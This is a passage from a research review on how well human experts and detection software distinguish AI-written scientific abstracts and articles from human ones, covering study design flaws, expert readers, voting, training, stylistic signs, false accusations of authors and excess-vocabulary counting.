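The order of the tasks is a simpler explanation. The editors judged the pairs after judging the same texts one by one, so they were seeing each text for the second time. The pairs may also have been easier because both texts covered the same subject. A dry topic can make the human and AI versions sound equally mechanical, and a direct comparison removes that effect. In the formula, √2 becomes √(2(1 − r)) if the two impressions have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0.7 would raise the prediction from 61%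 to 70%.

The gap between prediction and result could also be due to chance. If each editor judged all 32 texts and all 16 pairs, and assuming their answers are independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five.

### Whether the reader knows the subject

In one study, orthopaedic specialists did worse than a reader from outside their field. Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, gave 21 abstracts to seven doctors. Ten abstracts came from leading orthopaedic journals, and ChatGPT wrote the other 11 given only a topic. Three professors of orthopaedics got 31.7% right and three trainees got 34.9%. The seventh reader, an experienced researcher from another specialty with an interest in statistics, got 76.2%.

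Makiev and colleagues conclude that neither expertise nor research background made a meaningful difference, but seven readers are too few to support that. The outsider got 16 of 21 right, and if seven people guessed every abstract by coin toss, at least one would do that well about 9% of the time. Even if the outsider's skill was real, we can't tell from one person whether it came from the interest in statistics, the distance from orthopaedics or something else.

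The surgeons' failure is harder to attribute to luck. Together they were right 42 times out of 126, so reversing every answer would have made them right 84 times. They may have mixed up the two kinds of writing, or a few misleading abstracts may have lowered everyone's score. The same explanations are possible for the linguists in Casal and Kessler's study.

This study's table is safer to quote than its text. The text gives the professors' hit rate as 7 of 23 AI abstracts, or 30.4%, while the table gives 7 of 33, or 21%. The table must be right, because three readers judged 11 AI abstracts each. The text also gives 12 out of 30 as 20% instead of 40%.

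The veterinary study offers weak evidence that expertise helps. Seven of the 13 specialists spotted the AI abstract on the subject most of them knew well, compared with four on each of the less familiar subjects. With 13 readers, a difference of three could easily be due to chance, and it shrank to one after they read the introductions and references.

Subject knowledge probably helps when the AI text contains mistakes that an expert can catch. Cheng's experts had such mistakes to find and had just read the papers. The urologists mostly had none to find, because the models had the real results. This would explain why expertise seems to matter in some studies and not in others, but no experiment here tests it directly.

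### Flaws that recur

Most panels are too small to measure average accuracy precisely. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, four physicists correctly identified 79% of the AI-written research proposals and 72% of the human ones, but individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. If readers' true accuracy typically varies by ten points around the average, the average for a panel of eight is uncertain by about seven points either way, however many texts each person reads. With 40 readers, the uncertainty falls to about three points.

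Short tests also add noise. A reader who is right 60% of the time in the long run could easily get anywhere from 8 to 17 of 21 abstracts right, or 38% to 81%. Much of the spread among Makiev's readers may be due to chance.

The human texts are not always free of AI involvement. This is only a risk with the recent abstracts in the urology study, but in the physics study the researchers deliberately ran all eight human proposals through ChatGPT to correct grammar and typing errors, so that small mistakes would not reveal a human author. That removes one clue but may add misleading traces of ChatGPT's style.

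Human and AI texts often differ in length and layout, which can inflate reviewers' accuracy. Cheng's abstracts are the clearest example. Lengths also differed in the urology study, and the three abstracts with almost no numerical results were all written by humans. Hack and colleagues had set a word limit for the models, but 35 of the 45 AI abstracts exceeded it.

The urologists also read everything in one fixed order, as did the student who judged the linguistics introductions. If readers improve with practice or get tired, the same texts become easier or harder to judge every time, and nobody can separate the effect of a text's position from the difficulty of the text itself.

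Showing reviewers several versions of the same work causes a similar problem, because they can judge by elimination. The physicists saw four proposals for each project without knowing how many were human. One physicist marked a proposal as AI because they had "already selected two humans", but each project had only one human proposal.

In some studies, the readers also had a stake in the result or may have seen the texts before. The 13 veterinary neurologists and the four physicists were all co-authors of the papers that reported their scores. Abani and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists might have read the published articles before the test and so could have recognised the human version from memory.

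A sound design can fix most of this without much expense. *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?* (Sebo, 2025) already provides suitable material: 100 medical abstracts from 2000, before authors could use language models, and 100 that ChatGPT wrote from the full text of the same papers. Both versions describe the same study, so a dated topic can't reveal which one a person wrote, although dated phrasing might. Sebo tested ChatGPT itself on the abstracts, and it misjudged nearly half of them.

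To test human experts, researchers would replace the AI abstracts with new ones from current models, matched to the originals in length and headings. They would also need to check the new abstracts for factual errors, so that the analysis could separate readers who recognised the prose from readers who caught a mistake. At least 40 readers from outside the research team would each see only one version of any paper, in a separate random order for each reader. The researchers would then publish every individual answer, so that others could calculate each reader's hit rate and false-alarm rate and see whether a few very good readers had raised the average.

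## Are some readers reliably good at it?

The gap between the best and the worst of the four physicists could be luck, since there were so few readers and texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested individual readers on enough texts to rule out luck. They found five people who were very good at telling AI-written magazine and news articles from human ones, although one of the five later failed badly on text from a new model.

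### The five expert readers

The researchers took 150 articles of about 700 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. The researchers split the 300 texts into five experiments of 60, each half human and half AI. For two of the experiments, they altered the AI texts to make them harder to recognise. Readers judged one text at a time, in random order and without its title, and wrote a paragraph explaining each answer. Nobody told them which answers were wrong.

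Nine people took part in the first experiment, which used GPT-4o. Four rarely or never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d-prime of about 0.1, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five used language models for writing daily or weekly, and most worked as editors, proofreaders or writers. They caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%, for a d-prime of about 3.2.

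Only these five continued to the other experiments. The table gives each reader's hit rate and false-alarm rate, in percent.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, altered | o1-pro | o1-pro, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 |
| 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 |
| 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
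| 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The 92.7% is a little inflated, because readers were chosen for the panel based on high scores in the first experiment. One of five pilot readers had done almost perfectly, so Russell and colleagues recruited ten more freelancers with a similar background. Each recruit first judged five articles that at least three of the pilot readers had got wrong. Five of the ten got four or more right and went on to the full set of 60, and four of those five reached the required 90%.

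Someone guessing would get at least four out of five right 19% of the time, but at least 54 out of 60 only about once in 20 billion tries, so the skill is real. But six of the ten candidates didn't qualify, even though all ten used language models often and had edited AI-written text for work. Frequent use is evidently not enough, although the paper's title suggests it is.

The four later experiments are a fairer test because they used new articles. The five readers averaged a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, for a d-prime of 2.6. Most of the drop comes from Reader 3, who caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro and then none of the 30 altered ones. Reader 3 treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study, wrote informally. The other four readers averaged a hit rate of 94% over the same experiments.

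Reader 2 had trouble in the Claude experiment, wrongly flagging 30% of the human articles as AI-written. This reader had never used Claude and relied more than the others on words that ChatGPT overuses. Three other readers who were also unfamiliar with Claude did not have this trouble.

The panel's majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a text by o1-pro that the panel judged to be human-written. The panel flagged none of the 150 human articles as AI-written. This is an excellent result, but a panel that wrongly flags 2% of human articles on average could also get it by chance.

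The implications for peer review are less clear. Russell and colleagues deliberately looked for the upper limit of human ability, so results from their five readers are little evidence of how common that ability is. The researchers make no claim about scientific papers, and all their AI texts came from models released in 2024.

### When a vote helps

If five readers are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

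P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 90%, this gives 99%. At lower levels of skill the benefit shrinks, and below 50% a vote makes things worse:

| Each reader right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 53% | 56% |
| 39% | 30% |

If each reader were right 53% of the time, as the urologists were, it would take about 450 independent readers for the majority to be right 90% of the time. The bottom row is the accuracy of Casal and Kessler's linguists.

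A majority vote can make flags from moderately skilled readers much more reliable. If five readers each catch 70% of AI-generated papers and wrongly flag 15% of human-written ones, about the rates of Gao's reviewers, their majority would catch 84% and wrongly flag under 3%. If 5 papers in 100 are AI-generated, a flag from the majority would be right 62% of the time, compared with 20% for a flag from a single reader.

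All of this depends on readers making mistakes independently, and they can easily make the same ones. Suppose each reader is right 98% of the time on the easy four fifths of the texts and 58% of the time on the hard fifth. Each reader still averages 90%, but the majority is right only 93% of the time instead of 99%. If every reader misjudges the same tenth of the texts and gets the rest right, the vote is right 90% of the time, no more often than a single reader. A panel whose members all learned the same signs from the same model would be at risk of sharing mistakes in this way.

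Russell's readers apparently made their mistakes independently. If they did, their individual error rates in each experiment imply that the majority vote should have been wrong on about 1.3 of the 300 articles, and it was wrong on one. A single error is weak evidence, but it fits the readers' written explanations, which show that they attended to different things. Independence also explains how the vote stayed correct on the altered o1-pro articles without Reader 3's help, which required at least three of the other four readers to be right about every article.

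Expert votes are expensive, though. Each reader cost $865 for 300 articles, so a panel of five costs about $14 per article. Having a panel read the 75,000 peer reviews NeurIPS collected in 2025 would cost more than a million dollars, even if reviews took no longer to judge than magazine articles.

### Can other readers learn it?

Russell's experts had picked up their skill at work. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether ordinary readers could learn some of that skill in one sitting. They showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Each person judged 17 randomly chosen pairs, plus three attention checks. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been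 right.

Readers with this feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. The confidence intervals, 62 to 68% and 52 to 59%, do not overlap. In the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial. At that rate, a reader would go from being right roughly 53% of the time at the start to 75% after twenty trials, although the actual scores went up and down a lot. The group without feedback did not improve.

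Feedback also reduced misplaced confidence. Without it, people were less accurate the more confident they felt, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the top of the confidence scale. This was partly because they found the AI passages easier to read but assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. With feedback, the most confident answers were also the most accurate. But the study's main statistical model did not find a clear link between confidence and accuracy in that group, so it is safer to say that feedback removed misplaced confidence than that it taught people to know when they were right.

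The gain is small compared with what Russell's readers could do. By the formula for pairs, 65.1% corresponds to a d-prime of 0.55 and 55.4% to 0.19. The passages were also much shorter than Russell's articles. Still, one short session raised accuracy by an average of ten points, which is better than earlier training achieved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment using text from the older model GPT-3, where training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

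Milička and colleagues used a single model and tested people in the same session in which they learned, so their study cannot show whether the skill would last. Russell's table of readers is more informative, because it covers five readers through two changes of model. Four kept their skill, and one lost it almost completely.

Detection software fails in a similar way. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier versions and tested them on rewrites by the next one, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 new versions, but 27% for GPT-5 and under 4% for Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. Those two versions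 differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

Unlike word counters, most of Russell's readers used more than vocabulary. But if human skill follows the same pattern, it will work on most new models and then fail suddenly on one of them. The reader might not notice, because editors and reviewers seldom find out who really wrote a paper. Milička's participants who received no feedback were confident in rules that didn't work.

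### People and detection software

Good detectors now wrongly flag far fewer human texts than most readers do, but the share of AI texts they miss varies widely. On Russell's 300 articles, the better of two versions of Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 99.3% of the AI texts, the same as the expert vote, but wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones, while the vote flagged none. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on research abstracts. Neither flagged any of 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, whereas the urologists called 38% of their human abstracts AI. Pangram missed under 3% of the new abstracts a model wrote from the same articles, and GPTZero missed about 16%. When the model only reworded the original abstracts, Pangram missed 36% and GPTZero 62%. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram wrongly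 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from the control period. General-purpose language models have improved too. In Russell's study, GPT-4o caught at most 78% of the AI articles, with 11% false alarms, even when it had the experts' own list of signs. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that by November 2026 the leading models were competitive with Pangram on 36,427 documents and could quote the passages that marked a text as AI-written. An individual reader as good as Russell's best can still match this software on magazine articles, but no panel of scientists has come close to it on abstracts.

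### Experience with models or knowledge of the subject?

Most of the scientists and physicians in the earlier experiments knew their subject well, but many did little better than guessing. Russell's readers had no special knowledge of the topics and did very well. One explanation is that experience with AI-written text matters more than expertise in its subject.

Other results also suggest that experience with language models helps. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people who study or work with language models, each in their native language. They averaged 87.6% accuracy over 16 collections of text, mostly judging texts in pairs. In an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke*, reviewers with prior experience of language models were more accurate than those without it. Teaching experience, by contrast, seems to help little. Ramos lists a study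 in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, for a d-prime of about 0.5.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the experienced readers and the subject experts nearly always read different texts. Russell's readers were also mostly people who edit for a living, so their skill could come partly from years of close reading. Milička and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more often were more accurate, but the confidence intervals leave room for a sizeable difference between daily users and people who never use AI, and the question was about use in general. One of Russell's four poor readers used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, but worked in finance and did not write with them. People probably learn more about recognizing AI prose by rewriting it for hours than by asking a model questions.

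Research prose may be too conventional for either kind of expertise to help. People write abstracts to a formula, so a model that follows the same formula leaves reviewers little to notice. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises a survey in which reviewers in human–computer interaction, who are presumably more used to chatbots than surgeons are, did not do significantly better than chance on abstracts. Wang and colleagues list an earlier test in which six frequent users of language models judged Reddit posts and research abstracts by GPT-3.5. Their accuracy ranged from 41% to 94%.

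Genre affects how accurate even experienced readers are. In Wang's experiments, accuracy was 80% on pairs of Vietnamese news articles but 51% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues think that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it. The training data also contains a great many abstracts, so models may imitate those well too.

But not all research texts were hard to judge. One PhD student in the same study was right about 80% of 300 Russian academic summaries, judged one at a time, and an undergraduate with research experience in AI detection got 99.8% of 400 pairs of English peer reviews right. Both had seen labelled examples first. Each result comes from one person, but hundreds of judgments are enough to establish that person's skill.

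The linguistics introductions are the strongest evidence against the idea that scientific writing is too conventional to show who wrote it. In their paper on that experiment, *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas found that about 28% of the human-written introductions left out at least one of the three main parts of the standard pattern, usually the one that points to a gap in earlier research. The models nearly always included all three. The student who got 90% right named the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 of the 120 answers, and writing style for only 15. So readers can sometimes recognize AI text because it follows convention more closely than scientists do, at least if they have been told to look for this.

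Abstracts offer less of this kind of evidence, partly because they are short. A rough calculation suggests how much length matters. If each stretch of text gives a reader fresh and equally useful evidence, d-prime grows with the square root of the number of words. Russell's readers had a d-prime of 2.6 in the later experiments, on articles of about 750 words. For an abstract of 240 words:

2.6 × √(240/750) ≈ 1.5

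That would mean 77% correct on single texts, well above the urologists' 53%. If the assumption is roughly right, length alone can't explain the urologists' poor result. Their inexperience with AI-written prose, the conventions of the abstract, or the newer models could explain the rest.

The detector Pangram identified nearly all the abstracts that a 2025-generation model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote from full articles, so such abstracts do contain detectable signs of AI writing. People may still be unable to detect them, because software can add up many small differences in word choice that no reader would notice individually.

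On balance, experience with model prose seems more useful than knowledge of the subject for judging texts of several hundred words, and feedback or a good briefing can provide some of that experience. It is unclear whether this holds for abstracts by current models, because Russell's readers have never been tested on them and the specialists who have were not chosen for their skill at recognizing AI writing. An editor who wants to rely on a skilled reader would need to test that person on papers from the journal's field, and repeat the test when authors switch to a new model.

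## Which signs do readers rely on, and which are real?

A sign helps readers recognize AI writing only if it is more common in either AI or human text and they take it into account. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell and colleagues found that people named Emily or Sarah appeared more often in AI articles than in human ones. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned one of these names, but only one of the five expert readers noticed.

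A little algebra shows why accuracy needs both conditions. Suppose a sign appears in a share a of AI texts and a share h of human texts. A reader answers "AI" for a share u of the texts that have the sign and a share v of those that don't. Then:

hit rate = au + (1 − a)v

false-alarm rate = hu + (1 − h)v

hit rate − false-alarm rate = (a − h)(u − v)

A sign's effect on accuracy depends on how much more often it appears in AI texts than in human ones, and on how much more often the reader answers "AI" when it is present than when it is absent. If either difference is zero, the sign doesn't help. If half the texts are AI-written, accuracy is 50% plus half the product of the two differences. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, and a reader answers "AI" for 80% of texts with it and 30% of texts without it. The product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the reader is right 55%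 of the time. If readers treat a sign as evidence of AI when it is more common in human texts, or the reverse, the product is negative and they do worse than guessing.

Researchers mostly study what readers rely on by asking them. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues collected written comments from readers with machine-learning training who had judged abstracts from that field. Such comments show what readers believe swayed them, which may differ from what actually did. The comments are also better used as examples than as statistics, because Claude sorted them into types and one researcher checked a tenth of the sorting. The resulting table wrongly lists two comments as mistaken suspicions of AI, when a model had generated both abstracts.

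### Vagueness and missing numbers

Reviewers often complain that AI abstracts are vague. The urologists in Hack and colleagues' study mainly cited a generic impression and a lack of concrete clinical detail, and the clinicians in the otolaryngology study gave similar reasons. An abstract felt AI-generated to one of Akpinar's readers because it gave no results, but a person had written it. Another reader took the numbers in an abstract as a sign of a human author and was right.

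In the urology study, this sign pointed the wrong way. The last column below divides the average count of numbers by the average length.

| Who wrote the abstract | Average words | Average count of numbers | Numbers per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 316 | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 283 | 36.3 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 265 | 34.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 290 | 65.8 | 22.7 |

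All three models used more numbers per word than the human authors did, and GPT-5.5 used more than twice as many. A reader who answered "AI" whenever an abstract had few numbers would have done worse than guessing. The prompt included a rule about numbers, which may have drawn attention to them and led the models to use more.

The urologists' answers don't fit their stated reasons very well either. They called GPT-5.5's abstracts AI most often, but if a lack of numbers had been their main sign of AI, they should have taken those abstracts for human more often than any others. Perhaps they found long strings of figures mechanical, as Hack and colleagues suggest, in which case too many numbers can arouse suspicion as well as too few. Or they may have meant something other than numbers by "clinical detail", since an abstract can contain 66 figures and still leave out what they mean for a patient.

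Vagueness is probably a better sign when the model is weak or knows little about the study. *The Great AI Witch Hunt* (Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 17 reviewers in human–computer interaction about passages that AI had helped to write. The reviewers found these passages more readable and more informative, but they missed a "human touch" and found that the passages often lacked research details and the authors' own reflections.

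### Openings, endings and the order of an argument

The best measurements of how AI texts are organised come from *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, the study of linguistics introductions. Four models each wrote two introductions for each of 76 papers, one with a guide to the standard pattern and one without, for a total of 608. GPT-5.5 divided every introduction, human and AI, into passages and labelled what each passage did. The labels cover three main parts (background, the gap in earlier research, and the new study) and ten smaller steps within them. On a test set, GPT-5.5 assigned 90% of sentences to the same main part as an expert did, compared with 91% for two trained students.

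These are the results for introductions written without the guide:

| Author | Share of passages giving background | Steps used, out of 10 | Introductions that return to an earlier part | Different sequences of parts in 76 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 59.5% | 5.3 | 66% | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.1% | 6.3 | 70% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.5% | 6.2 | 74% | 24 |
| Gemma 4 | 60.6% | 6.1 | 67% | 14 |
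| Qwen 3.5 | 54.4% | 6.8 | 95% | 35 |

The models all use more steps than the human authors, who choose among them. No other difference clearly separates every model from people. For example, only GPT-5.5 devotes significantly more of its passages to background than people do, and Qwen's introductions follow almost as many different sequences as the human ones.

The models also began more of their introductions by claiming that the topic is important, in 58% to 84% of cases depending on the model and prompt, compared with 46% for the human authors. Another 32% of the human introductions began with earlier research, compared with at most 12% for any model. The exact figures for claims of importance are uncertain because GPT-5.5 was much worse than the students at labelling them.

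None of these signs is strong enough to explain how the student reader got 90% of the answers right. About 72% of the human introductions contained all three main parts, compared with about 95% of those Claude wrote without the guide. A reader who answered "AI" for every complete introduction and "human" for every other one would be right only 61% or 62% of the time. The order of the parts is even less useful for these texts. Among the introductions the student read, 15% of the human ones and 13% of Claude's followed the standard order. When Claude had the guide, its share rose to 63%.

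The student may therefore have combined several weak signs, or may have reacted to the prose. Sadallah and colleagues favour structure as the explanation because of the reasons the student gave, but they had briefed the student to look for structure, so those reasons are weak evidence. They also colour-coded the parts of half the introductions, and the student got 54 of 60 right both with and without the colours. Sadallah and colleagues think the student was doing the same analysis mentally, but a reader who relied partly on style would also gain little from the colours. Giving readers only an outline of each introduction would settle whether they need the prose.

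There is less evidence about endings. Russell's expert readers often recognised AI articles by vague, optimistic conclusions and by repeated sentence patterns, such as lists of exactly three things. They mentioned sentence structure in 36% of their explanations. But the articles they read came from newspapers and magazines, and human-written research papers also tend to end predictably. Openings have the same problem. One of Akpinar's readers objected to an abstract that began "This paper proposes". A model had generated it, but many computer scientists begin their abstracts with those words.

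### Length, rhythm and readability

AI texts tend to be more alike than human ones. In the urology study, the standard deviation of length was 99 words for the human abstracts and 33 for the AI ones. Every AI abstract had between 241 and 377 words, and about half of the human ones would also fall in that range if their lengths follow a bell curve. A reader who knew the range could have identified every AI abstract while wrongly flagging only about half of the human ones, which is much better than the urologists did. But the experiment's design partly explains this advantage, because all the models had the same word limit and the human abstracts came from eight journals.

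AI-written prose may also be more uniform in quality. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing* (2026), 46 abstracts by ChatGPT and DeepSeek scored higher and more consistently than 23 human abstracts, especially for clarity and coherence.

Uniformity is hard to use as a sign, however, because it is visible only across many texts. A reviewer with a single abstract can't see that a model's other abstracts are the same length. An editor who handles hundreds of submissions is more likely to notice.

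A reader can observe rhythm within a single text. Detection software often measures "burstiness", which is how much the sentences vary, and perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If a model gives each word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Cheng and colleagues found that their AI abstracts scored lower than the originals on both measures.

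Khera, Pedroso and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Writing in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared 12 AI-generated and 22 human essays on stroke and related conditions. The AI essays again had lower perplexity, and they were also shorter and less complex. GPTZero, which analyses features of this kind, classified all the AI essays and 21 of the 22 human ones correctly, though it based its answers on limited segments of the text. Editorial board members of the journal *Stroke* misclassified 7 of the 22 human essays, so they evidently could not make full use of the differences between the texts.

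Readability formulas pick up differences that are probably too small for a person to see. Zou, Kuek and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of text readability and writing styles*, took 150 recent papers in linguistics and computer science, removed the abstracts, and had the Chinese model Kimi write new ones. The median score for Flesch Reading Ease, where higher means easier, was 17.0 for the human abstracts and 11.5 for Kimi's. The formula is:

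206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

If sentence length is the same, a gap of 5.5 points is a difference of 0.065 syllables per word, or one extra syllable every 15 words. Both scores are near the bottom of a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100, so most people would find either kind of abstract difficult to read.

The other results suggest that Kimi's words were longer but its sentences were not. The human and AI abstracts differed significantly on FORCAST, a formula based only on the number of one-syllable words, but not on Gunning Fog, SMOG or Linsear, which all depend partly on sentence length. Lexical density, the share of words that carry content instead of grammar, was 66.3% in Kimi's abstracts and 63.7% in the human ones, a difference of about five words in a 200-word abstract.

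Studies have found conflicting results on whether AI text has a more varied vocabulary than human text. Zou and colleagues found slightly less variety in AI abstracts, where 61% of Kimi's words were distinct, compared with 64% in the human abstracts. Shan, Lee and Hao found much more variety in the generated texts they studied. The two studies used different models and types of text, and the lengths may have differed too. Zou and colleagues' measure falls as a text gets longer, because words start to repeat, so Kimi would score lower if it wrote longer abstracts. Results on complexity also conflict, as Kimi's abstracts were harder to read than the human ones, while the AI essays on stroke were less complex.

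A formula that counts syllables can't measure how fluent a text seems to readers, because it can't detect whether one sentence leads naturally to the next. But readers' sense of fluency can also mislead them. One of Akpinar's readers praised a model-generated abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher" with a clear understanding of the problem.

### Words, grammar and tone

Skilled and unskilled readers both pay attention to vocabulary. Russell's unskilled readers were suspicious of any "fancy" or rare word, while the experts looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Vocabulary was the most common reason the experts gave, appearing in 53% of their explanations. It also led to some of their mistakes, usually when a human author used one of those words.

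Readers are probably wrong to treat unusual wording in general as a sign of AI. AI texts are on average more predictable than human ones (they have lower perplexity), so a surprising phrase should be slight evidence of a human author. Both models and people write odd phrases (o1-pro had penguins "stand on their own flippers"), and one of Akpinar's readers attributed "unnecessarily complicated phrases" to a model when a person had written them.

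Readers also disagree about grammar. Russell's unskilled readers expected people to make fewer errors than AI. The experts knew that people make more, and treated small errors as a sign of a human author. This sign should work better on drafts than on published papers, because copy editors remove many of the errors. It also works less well when authors use a language model to correct their English, because the errors disappear even though the ideas and most of the sentences may still be theirs.

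A neutral tone is a poor sign of AI authorship in research prose, where nearly everyone is expected to sound neutral. Even with magazine articles, Russell's unskilled readers wrongly flagged many human texts because they associated neutrality with AI. An informal tone is also an unreliable sign of a human author. It misled the expert who failed on o1-pro. That expert never mentioned formality in the two preceding experiments, but did so in 67% of explanations for the o1-pro experiment and 83% for the one with altered articles.

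### Human authors accused of using AI

Wrong ideas about these signs can harm authors. In November 2023, a reviewer dismissed a paper by the ecologist Elizabeth Wolkovich and her co-authors as "obviously" the work of ChatGPT. The editor wasn't sure but called the writing style "unusual". In *I've been mistaken for a chatbot*, Wolkovich (2024) writes that she hadn't used ChatGPT for any of the paper. She began collecting saved versions of the manuscript as proof, then decided that authors shouldn't have to prove this.

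The reviewer apparently meant no great offence and added that there was nothing wrong with getting help. The journal allowed authors to use ChatGPT if they disclosed it. But Wolkovich had not declared any use, so she took the remark as an accusation of fraud, made without evidence. Nobody told her exactly what had seemed unusual, though the journal suggested changing some phrases to sound less like ChatGPT, including "the tyranny of terroir", which she had written herself. Some readers who commented on her blog post found her style idiosyncratic. If her style was what bothered the reviewer, then the reviewer had treated individuality as evidence of AI.

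The consequences of a mistake can be far worse for a student. Akpinar and colleagues describe a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled in early 2025 after faculty members judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. He said he had used AI only to check grammar. Whether he was falsely accused is disputed, unlike in Wolkovich's case, but the university relied on the same kind of judgment.

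Experiments give some idea of how often experts wrongly suspect human authors of using AI. The *Stroke* editors' error rate on human essays was 32%, within the 7% to 44% range of the panels described earlier. Akpinar's readers suspected AI involvement in 18 of 32 judgments (56%) of human-written abstracts, although the abstracts all dated from before ChatGPT. In 15 of those 18 cases, they thought a model had only edited the text. This rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because two of the three possible answers involved AI, so a reader who picked at random would have suspected two thirds of the human abstracts. But the same readers suspected AI less often, in 13 of 33 judgments (39%), when a model had generated the whole abstract. Reviewers who haven't been asked to look for AI probably suspect it much less often.

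Reviewers may be more likely to misjudge authors who are not native English speakers. One of Akpinar's readers first attributed a human-written abstract to a non-English speaker, then decided that its structure might point to a language model. For *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) interviewed 14 people involved in ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, nearly all of whom had experience of working in English as an additional language. Reviewers told them that flowery language, repetition and words like "delve" suggested ChatGPT, which in turn suggested a non-native author. Some admitted that this lowered their opinion of the research.

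One reviewer said she found it hard to trust authors who couldn't get their writing right, and she counted signs of AI against them. She then remembered she had just said the same about grammatical errors and laughed, "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" An author can seem careless for leaving errors in or untrustworthy for using ChatGPT to remove them.

Lepp and Smith also analysed 76,453 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2024. Papers with more authors from countries where English is less widely spoken received lower ratings and more criticism of their writing, even after adjustment for the reviewers' other comments. The gaps seemed to shrink after ChatGPT appeared, but for most groups the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was authors in China, whose ratings no longer differed from the average. This analysis can't show whether suspicion of AI affected any score,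 and the interviews were too few to show how common the attitude is. None of these studies compared false-alarm rates for native and non-native authors, which would measure the extra risk directly.

Some authors already write with such reviewers in mind. Lepp and Smith's interviewees used ChatGPT to correct their English and then tried to remove whatever might reveal it. If many authors do this, the familiar signs will become rarer in AI-edited papers but will still appear in papers by authors who never used AI and saw no reason to check for them. Wolkovich wondered whether she would have to change her style again if she gave up her own phrases and the next model learned from their replacements.

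## How has the vocabulary of scientific papers changed?

Researchers can estimate how far AI writing has spread by counting words, without judging any single paper. Language models use some words much more often than human authors did, and these marker words suddenly became common in scientific papers after ChatGPT's release. "Delve" is the best-known example. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, and most later studies follow their approach.

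### Counting excess words

Kobak and colleagues based their method on studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They first recorded which words appeared in each abstract, so an abstract that uses "delve" five times counts the same as one that uses it once. A word's frequency, p, is the share of a year's abstracts that contain it.

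Next they projected how common each word would have been in 2024 without language models. They used only the frequencies from 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT could already have affected those from 2023. Kobak and colleagues extended the change between those two years for another two years:

q = p(2022) + 2 × [p(2022) − p(2021)]

If a word had become less common, they assumed its frequency would stay at the 2022 level instead of falling further, which keeps the estimated excess small.

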